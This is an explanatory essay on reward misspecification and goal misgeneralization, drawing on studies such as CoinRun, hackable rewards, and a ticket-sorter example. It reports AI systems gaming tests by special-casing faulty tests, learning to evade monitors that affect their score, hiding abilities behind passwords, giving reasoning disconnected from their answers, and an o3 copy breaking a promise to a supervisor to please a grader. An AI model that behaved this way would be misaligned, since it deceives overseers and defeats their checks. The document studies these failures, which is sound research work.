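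Experiments also suggest that accuracy is a weak guide to the results of training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models pick the correct answer out of four. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how useful they were for selecting among finished answers. But when 17 reward models were used for reinforcement learning, decent and good ones, scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark, produced similar results. Some high scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) even found a negative correlation between accuracy on this benchmark and improvement in the trained language models.

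One reason is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model at either level can produce much slower improvement than one at the other, because its scores for the starting policy's answers vary less. A poor result after training may therefore come from a reward that ranks answers correctly but scores them too close together for the policy to learn quickly.

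### Hackable rewards

An engineer might accept an incomplete reward if raising its score could never make the true result worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They write J₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under reward 1, and J₂(π) for the same under reward 2. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

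J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from π to π′ is an improvement under one reward and a loss under the other.

The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally. The robot has eight possible plans, one for each combination of rooms. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no plan scores higher than another on the proxy while cleaning fewer rooms.

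The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic and bedroom on 60% of days and does nothing on the rest. It averages 1.2 points a day under both rewards. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every day earns 1 point a day under the proxy and 2 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy's action probabilities can all shift slightly without the policy leaving the set. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers the set of all policies. It also covers the set of all policies that score close to the best on the proxy, so looking only at well-trained systems doesn't avoid the problem.

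On a more restricted set of policies, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, the true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial. The robot with eight plans is an example. Some, but not all, infinite sets that contain no open set also allow such proxies. But the guarantee can be narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that its repaired reward is unhackable on a set of just two policies, the best one for that reward and a reference policy.

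Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because training may never reach the policies that cause trouble. Their definition also counts cases where the proxy undervalues an excellent policy that training was unlikely to find. Since nearly all imperfect rewards are hackable, hackability does little to explain any particular failure. To blame the reward, an engineer should show that it favoured the bad behaviour that occurred.

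### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts and answers

Recent benchmarks show that reward models make many more mistakes on some unfamiliar inputs. RewardBench 2 consists mostly of previously unused questions from real users, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Part of this drop is due to the format, because the new test offers four answers instead of two, which lowers the score from guessing from 50% to 25%. A model that judges each pair of answers correctly 91% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the best of four only about 75% of the time (0.91³).

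The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored very differently depending on the test. It led the RewardBench 2 table with 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding a particular letter. *RMGAP* (2026) tested whether reward models adjust to the style a user asks for. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits a legal query but not a workshop for teenagers. The Skywork model chose correctly in 68.0% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In tests by Fein and colleagues, it agreed with a user's wrong answer 31% of the time on questions it could answer correctly.

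Changes to the answers may do more damage than changes to the questions. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which accuracy was 72.3% on familiar data. It fell to 70.29% when researchers translated the questions and to 65.69% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. *reWordBench* (2025) found that edits which preserved the meaning or the correct ranking could push leading reward models well below chance. This matters because a policy's answers change during training and may become unlike any the reward model was trained on.

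Testing on familiar data can also make the wrong reward model look better. *GRAM* (2025) compared a discriminative reward model, which assigns a score directly, with a generative one, which outputs its preference as text. The discriminative model did better on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data. Even a benchmark with new questions can contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) found that surface features such as length, headings and apologetic refusals predicted many of the labels in RewardBench 2, so a high score may partly reflect those features.

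In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) offer a less laborious way to find failures. They search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for cases where two reward models disagree strongly, then have a trusted judge decide which is right. The software company could do this with its own inbox and ask clerks to examine only the disagreements. This method would still miss any mistake that both reward models make.

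### Adding a monitor

A company that finds a flaw in its reward may add a monitor, a second program that subtracts points for bad behaviour. In the refund example, the monitor might subtract 20 points from any reply that makes a false promise. One objection is that the reward model and the monitor together are just another reward function. The policy now maximizes the combined score, which has its own errors, and training favours whatever bad behaviour both programs miss.

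The problem is more serious when more bad replies score highly. If there is only one, a monitor that catches 95% of false promises will probably fix the problem. If 200 bad replies score above the best good one, the monitor will miss about ten, and a policy that maximizes the combined score will choose one of those. The second case is more likely in longer and more open-ended tasks, which give a system more ways to raise its score. A monitor also helps less if it learned from the same labels as the reward model and shares its mistakes.

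The objection is most convincing for systems that search very hard for points. A monitor can still prevent many ordinary failures, because some bad behaviour is easy to recognize and just went unchecked. The company could also use the monitor's findings only to alert staff and keep them out of the reward, so that training doesn't directly teach the system to evade the monitor. But if engineers keep retraining until the alerts stop, they may select a system that evades it anyway. If the monitor affects the score, the engineers need to repeat their matched comparisons on the combined reward, because their earlier audit tested a different reward.

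## Testing the trained system where reward and proxy come apart

If the reward favours the right queue on the tickets that failed, the engineer can test the sorter itself. This requires tickets on which the "hacked" shortcut gives the wrong answer, because it picks the right queue for most ordinary test tickets. The engineer can write break-in reports that lack the word, such as "Somebody is in my account", and tickets for the technical queue that contain it, such as "I hacked together a script for your API and it keeps crashing". Clerks label both kinds under the existing guide, so the reward stays the same.

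If the sorter sends the first kind to general and the second to security, the word explains both mistakes. If it sorts the second kind correctly, something else must be involved. Break-in reports in training also came through the old web form, so the sorter may rely on the form's layout. The engineer should list every feature that appeared with break-ins in training, then write a few dozen tickets that separate each feature from real break-ins and from the other features.

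### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. They trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin against a wall at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

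The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The code would have given 10 points for the coin wherever it was placed, so this was an application error.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes touch a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the visible coin more often than that, which suggests that it wasn't completely indifferent to coins. Shah and colleagues, who wrote the merge-button story, repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored almost the same whether or not it could see the coin.

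Varying the coin's position during training made agents more likely to reach it, with no change to the reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often in testing, and randomizing more levels helped further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to teach an agent to reach coins anywhere.

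An agent that doesn't pursue the coin might be following any of several proxies, such as moving right or reaching the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, a part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. An engineer who took those estimates as a record of what earns reward would wrongly conclude that the reward was misspecified.

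Small variations in training don't always break a habit like this. In another experiment, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

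### Colour, shape and chance

A third experiment used two visual features instead of a position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102 that excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

This is an application error only if the designers wanted lines. Training rewarded an object that was both yellow and a line, so it did not determine which feature should count when an object has only one of them.

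In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find out where the preference came from. They found that shrinking the image for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. In a simplified maze without this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when they made the line green, many agents preferred the line.

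The likely explanation is how computers store colour. Yellow is a mixture of the red and green channels, and an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. Agents that used the green channel would respond differently to a green line than agents that used the red channel. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, so the channel is probably only part of the explanation.

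The agents in each group were trained the same way and differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Even so, some preferred the green line and others the gem. The result of a test like this therefore applies only to the trained copy that was tested. If the software company retrains its sorter, even on the same tickets, it should run the test again.

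Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effects of training in more than one stage. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, most of them with one target followed by another. They then tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects. They gave every object a score, and used the scores to predict which object in a pair an agent would choose more often. The predictions were correct for about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though the agents had never had to choose between such pairs in training.

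Shape generally mattered more than colour this time, so the 89% result doesn't show a general preference for colour. Features of the first target also kept some of their value after training on the second. An engineer who looks for proxies only in the latest training data could therefore miss the source of a habit. Brown and Young used small mazes, one type of network and only one seed per agent, so the same pattern may not hold for large language models. They also built a simple model that predicted agents' preferences from their training history. Fitted only to agents with one training stage, it could predict the preferences of agents with two.

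### Surplus shields and a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues found that running a system for longer can make a proxy diverge from the intended aim. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster hits it. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but if a monster hits an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. The best plan is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

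Researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in training. Later in a long episode, the agent has often destroyed all the monsters, but it keeps collecting shields and misses apples. It still collected somewhat fewer shields and more apples than a policy that always put shields first. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200. The agent itself created the new situation by destroying the monsters, so a tester who watched only the start of each episode would have missed the problem.

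In another of their examples, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It gained points for each right sphere and lost points for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then introduced a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following this partner even as it lost points, and it did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

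The reward was correct throughout, and the agent received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have noticed the losses and tried another order. Training had also included a separate task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn. Shah and colleagues found this failure in an existing agent, but they designed many of their other examples to produce a failure. They say such examples don't give much information about how often the problem occurs in practice.

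### Telling a wrong aim from a lost ability

The sphere-visiting agent also failed when the researchers flipped its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, because the agent could no longer do the task. Following the bad partner is goal misgeneralization, because the agent still moved skilfully around obstacles but pursued the wrong aim. Both are application errors. Goal misgeneralization did more damage here, since an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the bad partner scored well below zero.

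A low score doesn't show which failure occurred, so testers need a separate measure of skill. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues separately counted the levels where the agent died or got stuck and the levels where it reached the end without the coin. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how long agents took to reach either object. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average and random agents took 96, so an agent that reaches the gem in 4 steps has kept its skill.

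Suppose customers start writing in Portuguese and the ticket sorter scatters their messages across all four queues. It probably can't read them, and the company should add Portuguese tickets to the training set. The "hacked" shortcut is a different problem, because the sorter can still read the tickets that shortcut affects.

Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a formal definition by comparing two explanations of what a policy does. One treats the policy as an agent that pursues some goal, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. In simplified notation:

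p_agent(τ) = sum over goals R of η(R) · p(τ given R)

p_device(τ) = sum over rules d of η(d) · p(τ given d)

Here τ is the path the policy takes, and η is the weight given to each goal or rule before seeing the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its paths.

Suppose a robot on a grid of 400 squares makes ten moves straight towards one corner. A device that picks among four directions at random would produce that path with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. An agent that wants to reach the corner and makes the right move 90% of the time would produce it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The corner is one of 400 possible goals, so we divide by 400 to get about 0.0009, which still makes the goal-directed explanation about 900 times as likely as the random device. The full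 calculation also includes many devices that don't move at random.

The researchers tried the definition on a small grid, using paths they constructed themselves rather than paths from trained networks. A path to the goal's old position got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that mostly wandered at random got 0.067. A fully successful policy also got 0.9999, so the definition needs the low-reward condition to tell success from failure. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues don't formally define what counts as low reward.

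Shah and colleagues proposed a definition of goal misgeneralization that doesn't require reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in a new setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean changing the prompt or training on a small amount of data. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but, without tuning, does a different task well.

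To test the sorter this way, the engineer could train a copy of it on 50 break-in tickets in customers' own words, and train a new network from scratch on the same 50. If the copy then routes 95% of unseen break-in tickets correctly and the new network routes only 40% correctly, the sorter already had most of the ability. If both route 40% correctly, the sorter may never have learned to recognize break-ins.

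### Applying the tests to language models

Neither definition is easy to apply to a chatbot. Researchers can list every square on a grid as a possible goal, but nobody has such a list for a language model. InstructGPT's shoplifting advice could come from an aim to inform the user, an aim to please the user, or a rule of continuing text in the style of a helpful web page. Which explanation looks more probable could depend heavily on the weights someone gives these possibilities in advance. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights are hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes impractical for large environments.

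The tuning test has a different problem, which is that a short period of training might teach a new ability instead of revealing an old one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that both can start from the same performance and both can improve accuracy. They propose measuring how much information a model absorbs in training:

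absorbed information = sum over training examples of (loss on the example before learning from it − final average loss on test data)

Suppose a model's loss starts at 2 bits per ticket and ends at 0.1. If the loss drops after five tickets, the model has absorbed about 5 × 1.9, or 9.5 bits. If it stays at 2 bits for 2,000 tickets before dropping, the model has absorbed about 3,800 bits. The smaller total is evidence that the model already had the ability, although part of an early drop may come only from learning the expected answer format.

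Failing to bring out an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it either. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the abilities without the password. But fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model is better at the task than the people writing them.

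Testers can often avoid these difficulties by choosing cases where the model's output shows what it can do. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, ten example dialogues in which a computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer only after the user answered. The model could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to ask a question first.

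Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They trained models on school maths problems rewritten as multiple-choice questions, with the correct answer always at option A. For comparison, they trained the same models with the options shuffled. They then tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After shuffled training, a small Qwen model got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it got about 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. Several larger Qwen models stayed accurate after the same training.

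The small model could still do some of the maths. In 29% of its test answers, its written reasoning contained the correct number but it chose a wrong option. A language model judge put the figure at 43%. In a further test, the model had to choose between a harmful and an honest way to earn a living. It chose the harmful one 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B, which suggests that it chose by position and had no preference for harm.

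Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled options, which repaired only some of them. Two of the three copies of the small Qwen model still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from other subjects. An engineer who repairs the ticket sorter should test it on tickets unlike the ones used for the repair.

Some proxies are harder to test because they coincide with the grader's judgement. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code that fools the engineer, so the engineer's labels can't be used to tell which one the agent learned. The tester needs another source of truth, such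 as code with a known hidden bug.

### How rare the distinguishing cases can be

Varying 2% of cases was enough in CoinRun, but such a small share may not always be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests smaller shares and defines the problem precisely.

They call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing situation, some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The shift is most worrying when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

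Suppose 100 of the company's 50,000 training tickets had been break-ins without the word "hacked", so α is 0.2%. A policy that only looks for the word loses one point on each of them, an average of 0.002 points per ticket. If training stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average, it may well stop at this policy. At deployment, such tickets make up 10% of the inbox, so the same policy loses an average of 0.1 points per ticket.

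Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this for scores between 0 and 1. If training can stop up to ε short of the best average score and α is no larger than ε, then some policy that training could stop at will pursue the proxy at deployment and lose more than β × C there. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which solutions the learning method tends to produce.

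They then varied α in three small grid worlds. In two of them, a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in a corner of the maze in one world and on a dish in the other. The third has keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, and the agent earns points only for opening chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible, but the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents kept pursuing the proxy in the corner and chest worlds until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The share needed therefore depends on the task, and CoinRun's 2% isn't a safe general target.

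### Giving more weight to the cases that matter

If distinguishing cases are rare, a company can try to make training concentrate on them without knowing in advance what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, the shortfall from the best possible score, which they measure on each level. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy π that does best against the least favourable mix of levels:

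minimize over π: the largest average regret that any mix of levels can produce

In practice, a second program called the adversary searches for levels where the policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those. If the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points out of a possible 1, so ordinary training gives it little incentive to change. The adversary can select only the other ten mazes, where the mouse's average regret is 1. The mouse can then improve only by learning to go to the cheese.

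Low scores would be a less reliable guide than regret. If some mazes have no route to the cheese, every policy scores zero there, and an adversary that looks for low scores could select only those mazes. An adversary that looks for high regret would avoid them, because their regret is zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the policy's average score will be within ε of the best possible on any deployment mix drawn from the same set of possible levels. The result holds for any α and β, though its basic version assumes the policy can see the whole level.

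Their experiments tested two practical approximations. One keeps a store of levels where the policy has had high regret and trains on them again. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to those levels to produce similar ones. Both need the best achievable score on each level, which the researchers either calculated exactly or estimated using the highest score the agent had achieved there.

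When only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, all versions learned to find the cheese in the corner world, while ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exact scores worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. The weaker versions each failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, because the adversary can't repeat a level that has never come up. With no distinguishing levels at all, ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its random changes could create some.

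The other failure came from poor estimates of regret. In the chest world, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it relied on the agent's own best score. If a level has three chests and the agent opens one, which is also the most it has ever opened there, the estimated regret is zero when the true regret is two. The adversary then stops using a level that the agent badly needs to train on. Calculating the exact best score solves this in a grid world. The best score is also easy to find for the ticket sorter, since it is one point on every ticket, but nobody knows the best possible score for an open-ended conversation with a customer.

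The method also needs the reward to be correct in the rare cases it concentrates on, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. If the routing guide still had its faulty rule about charges, a sorter that correctly sent the break-in with the three licences to security would have the highest possible regret on that ticket. The adversary would keep choosing tickets like it until the sorter sent them to billing.

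## Correct feedback that still teaches the wrong habit

The failures in the previous section appeared when a policy faced situations unlike those in its training. In 2025, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner produced a failure on test problems that came from the same source as the training problems. Every answer in their training data was correct, but the model cheated more after training than before.

### Honest solutions that taught cheating

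The researchers used short programming exercises, each with a few tests, one of them faulty. One exercise asked for the smallest of three numbers, and its faulty test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct program returns 0 and fails this test. One way to cheat is special-casing, which here means writing the program to return 20 whenever it receives exactly those three numbers.

The researchers told OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it special-cased 28% of the time. They had it attempt each exercise ten times and kept only honest solutions, which they checked with another language model and then by hand. They then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples, as though it had written them in response to the exercise alone.

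On new exercises, the trained model special-cased more often than before. But when the researchers left the instruction in place during training, honest solutions made the model cheat less. They also tried training on cheating solutions:

| Solutions in training | Instruction during training | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| honest | kept | less than the original model |
| honest | deleted | more than the original model |
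| cheating | kept | slightly more again |
| cheating | deleted | the most |

Training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as training on cheating solutions with it. This comparison exaggerates the effect, though, because a model trained with the instruction can learn to limit its cheating to cases where someone asks for it.

The likely cause is the reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote before each program, which was also in the training data. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In the smallest-number exercise, the model's reasoning included the idea of adding a condition to work around the faulty test, but the model wrote the correct program. Training without the instruction taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, and on a new exercise this thinking could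 lead to cheating.

This could outweigh the honest endings. Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests on 10% of exercises and cheats on half of those, for an overall cheating rate of 5%. Suppose that after training, it thinks about the tests on 32% of exercises and cheats on 30% of those. Its overall rate rises to 9.6%, even though it cheats less often when it thinks about the tests. If it had instead started out thinking about the tests on 90% of exercises and cheating on half of those, its overall rate would have fallen from 45% to 9.6%.

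Results on other models fit this pattern. The researchers trained three more OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before this training. All three still cheated more than copies trained on the same solutions with the instruction in place.

These results also count against a rival explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text doesn't seem to express it. Subliminal learning works mainly between copies of the same model, so it can't easily explain why the other models were affected. It may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

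The researchers confirmed the result only on these exercises and a multiple-choice version of them. They agreed that training on the programs without the reasoning would be valuable because it would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The model also trained only on a fixed set of good examples. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would keep producing new programs, and a sound reward would give zero to any that cheated. Longer training of that kind might well remove the habit.

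### Was the reward sound?

Keeping honest solutions and discarding the rest is equivalent to giving each solution a reward of one or zero. If the designers cared only about the programs, this reward was sound, because the cheating programs that the model wrote later would have received zero. In that case, the cheating was an application error. If the designers also wanted the model to write its programs without considering cheating, this was a specification error, because solutions received a reward of one despite reasoning that the designers would have rejected.

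The merge button story had the same ambiguity, but here an engineer can read the reasoning and ask whether the designers would have objected to it. Often they wouldn't have. In a random sample of ten passages, the researchers found two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. A careful programmer should notice when a test is wrong, so a reward that penalized every mention of the tests would itself be misspecified.

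The comparison between prompts is better evidence about the cause. The reward ignored reasoning whether or not the researchers kept the instruction, but cheating rose only when they deleted it. Ignoring the reasoning therefore wasn't enough to cause the failure, which also required a mismatch between the prompt that produced the solutions and the prompt used in training. "Application error" seems the better description because it also covers how people use a sound reward.

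A stricter reward might still have prevented the problem by rejecting the suspicious passages. But a model trained this way could learn to leave suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, much as a policy can learn to evade a monitor that affects its score. Keeping the original prompt would be a safer fix in this case.

### What a reward reinforces

Turner had expected a result like this because of an argument in his 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He proposed thinking of reward as a "cognition-updater", which strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is probably processing information about trash and cans at that moment, so the button strengthens habits like grabbing trash when it comes into view, without necessarily making the robot want the button pressed.

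The basic formula for training a language model by reinforcement learning shows why reasoning gets strengthened along with answers. For one exercise, in simplified notation:

change to the model ∝ reward × gradient of [log π(reasoning given exercise) + log π(program given exercise and reasoning)]

The gradient is the direction of change that most increases the quantity in brackets. A reward of one for an honest program therefore makes the reasoning before it more likely too, even if the reasoning didn't help. Training normally corrects this over many attempts, because reasoning that leads to cheating half the time gets only half as much reward as reasoning that never does, so it gradually becomes less common. The 2025 experiment removed this correction by keeping only honest endings and transferring the reasoning to a prompt where it had been less common.

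However, the experiment only suggests that training on a kind of written reasoning makes that reasoning more common, whereas Turner's claim is about computations inside the network. The gradient favours whatever internal change most easily makes the same words more likely, and that change might not strengthen the computation that first produced them.

Writers also disagree about whether trained systems come to pursue reward itself. A forum question titled *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms make reward the target. On this view, even a simple training method can produce a network that has learned to look for reward. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner replies that cheating isn't good evidence that a model pursues reward, because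 different motives can produce identical behaviour. Even a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may value reward for its own sake or treat it as a sign of what the user wants.

### Answers that ignore the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can also have little to do with its answer. This happened in the models that Mishra and colleagues trained on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. When asked how much more one juice box cost than another, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly worked out $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, and then chose A.

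This model chose a wrong option after correct reasoning in 19% of its answers when a program checked the reasoning's final number, and in 66% when a language model judged the reasoning. The program can miss good reasoning that ends with some other number, and the judge may accept flawed reasoning, so the biased model's true rate is uncertain. Both methods still found a large increase. After training with shuffled options, the program found no such cases and the judge found 6%. By the judge's count, the rate also rose from 2% to 29% in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, but reached only 5% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

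The training reward gave points for the correct option and the right format, but none for sound reasoning or for an answer that matched the reasoning. The order of training may also have mattered. The models first learned to give a letter alone, then a letter followed by reasoning, and they reasoned before answering only in the last stage. Some may have settled on A before their reasoning could affect the choice.

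Mishra and colleagues point out that an audit of the training data would have found nothing wrong, since every label was correct. Unlike the cheating on programming exercises, this failure depends on distribution shift, because choosing A loses points only once the correct answer moves to another option.

An engineer who read only the juice-box reasoning would have concluded that the model was working properly. In the programming experiment, the reasoning did reveal a likely source of the cheating. Written reasoning can therefore suggest explanations, but a model, like a person, may give reasons that played no part in its decision, so its account needs an independent check. One such check is to change the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes.

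### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is behaviour that changes with what a model believes its grader rewards. It is hard to detect on training cases because a sound grader and the developers agree on them. The same is true of other proxies that coincide with the grader's judgement.

One could tell a model that its grader wants something different. This worked in one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a 2026 report by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. However, models often recognize such a set-up as a test and choose what they think the tester wants to see.

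In their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore change the model's beliefs through training. They start with a choice that has no right answer, such as whether a Python program builds a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. They then describe two fictional worlds. In one, OpenAI's automated grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and in the other these preferences are reversed.

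A language model expands each description into a set of invented news articles, memos, training manuals and similar documents, about 4,600 for each party's preference. The two sets match in length and structure. They describe only what the grader and the users prefer, never how AI models behave, because otherwise a model could imitate the behaviour it had read about. The researchers train one copy of the model on each world's documents, give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

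If f is the use of comprehensions and R is the share of programs that have it, then:

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer f)

A model that uses comprehensions 70% of the time in the first world and 30% in the second has a grader gap of 40 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that follows the users has a negative gap.

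Giving the grader and another party opposing preferences avoids a problem that spoiled an earlier version of the test, in which the documents described only one party's preference and models assumed that others shared it. For example, the researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and used comprehensions. Similarly, if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might adopt it because it assumes users want the same thing.

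A difference in percentages can understate changes near 0% or 100%, so Højmark and colleagues also report the difference in log odds, where the log odds of a rate R are ln(R/(1 − R)). A rise from 50% to 59% adds about 0.4 to the log odds, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds about 2.4 because exceptions fall from one in ten to one in a hundred.

### A growing preference for the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved from early to late in a capability training run that included no safety training. They tested three features of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model followed the grader more as training went on, while its choices among the other three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python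 problems but smaller and less certain on some longer tasks.

Later copies may just have absorbed the documents better. The small changes among the other parties don't fully rule this out, since a model with almost no preference between users and leadership would show a small gap however well it absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the results.

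They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time with the first set and 9% with the second, a gap of 78 points. The early copy did so 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

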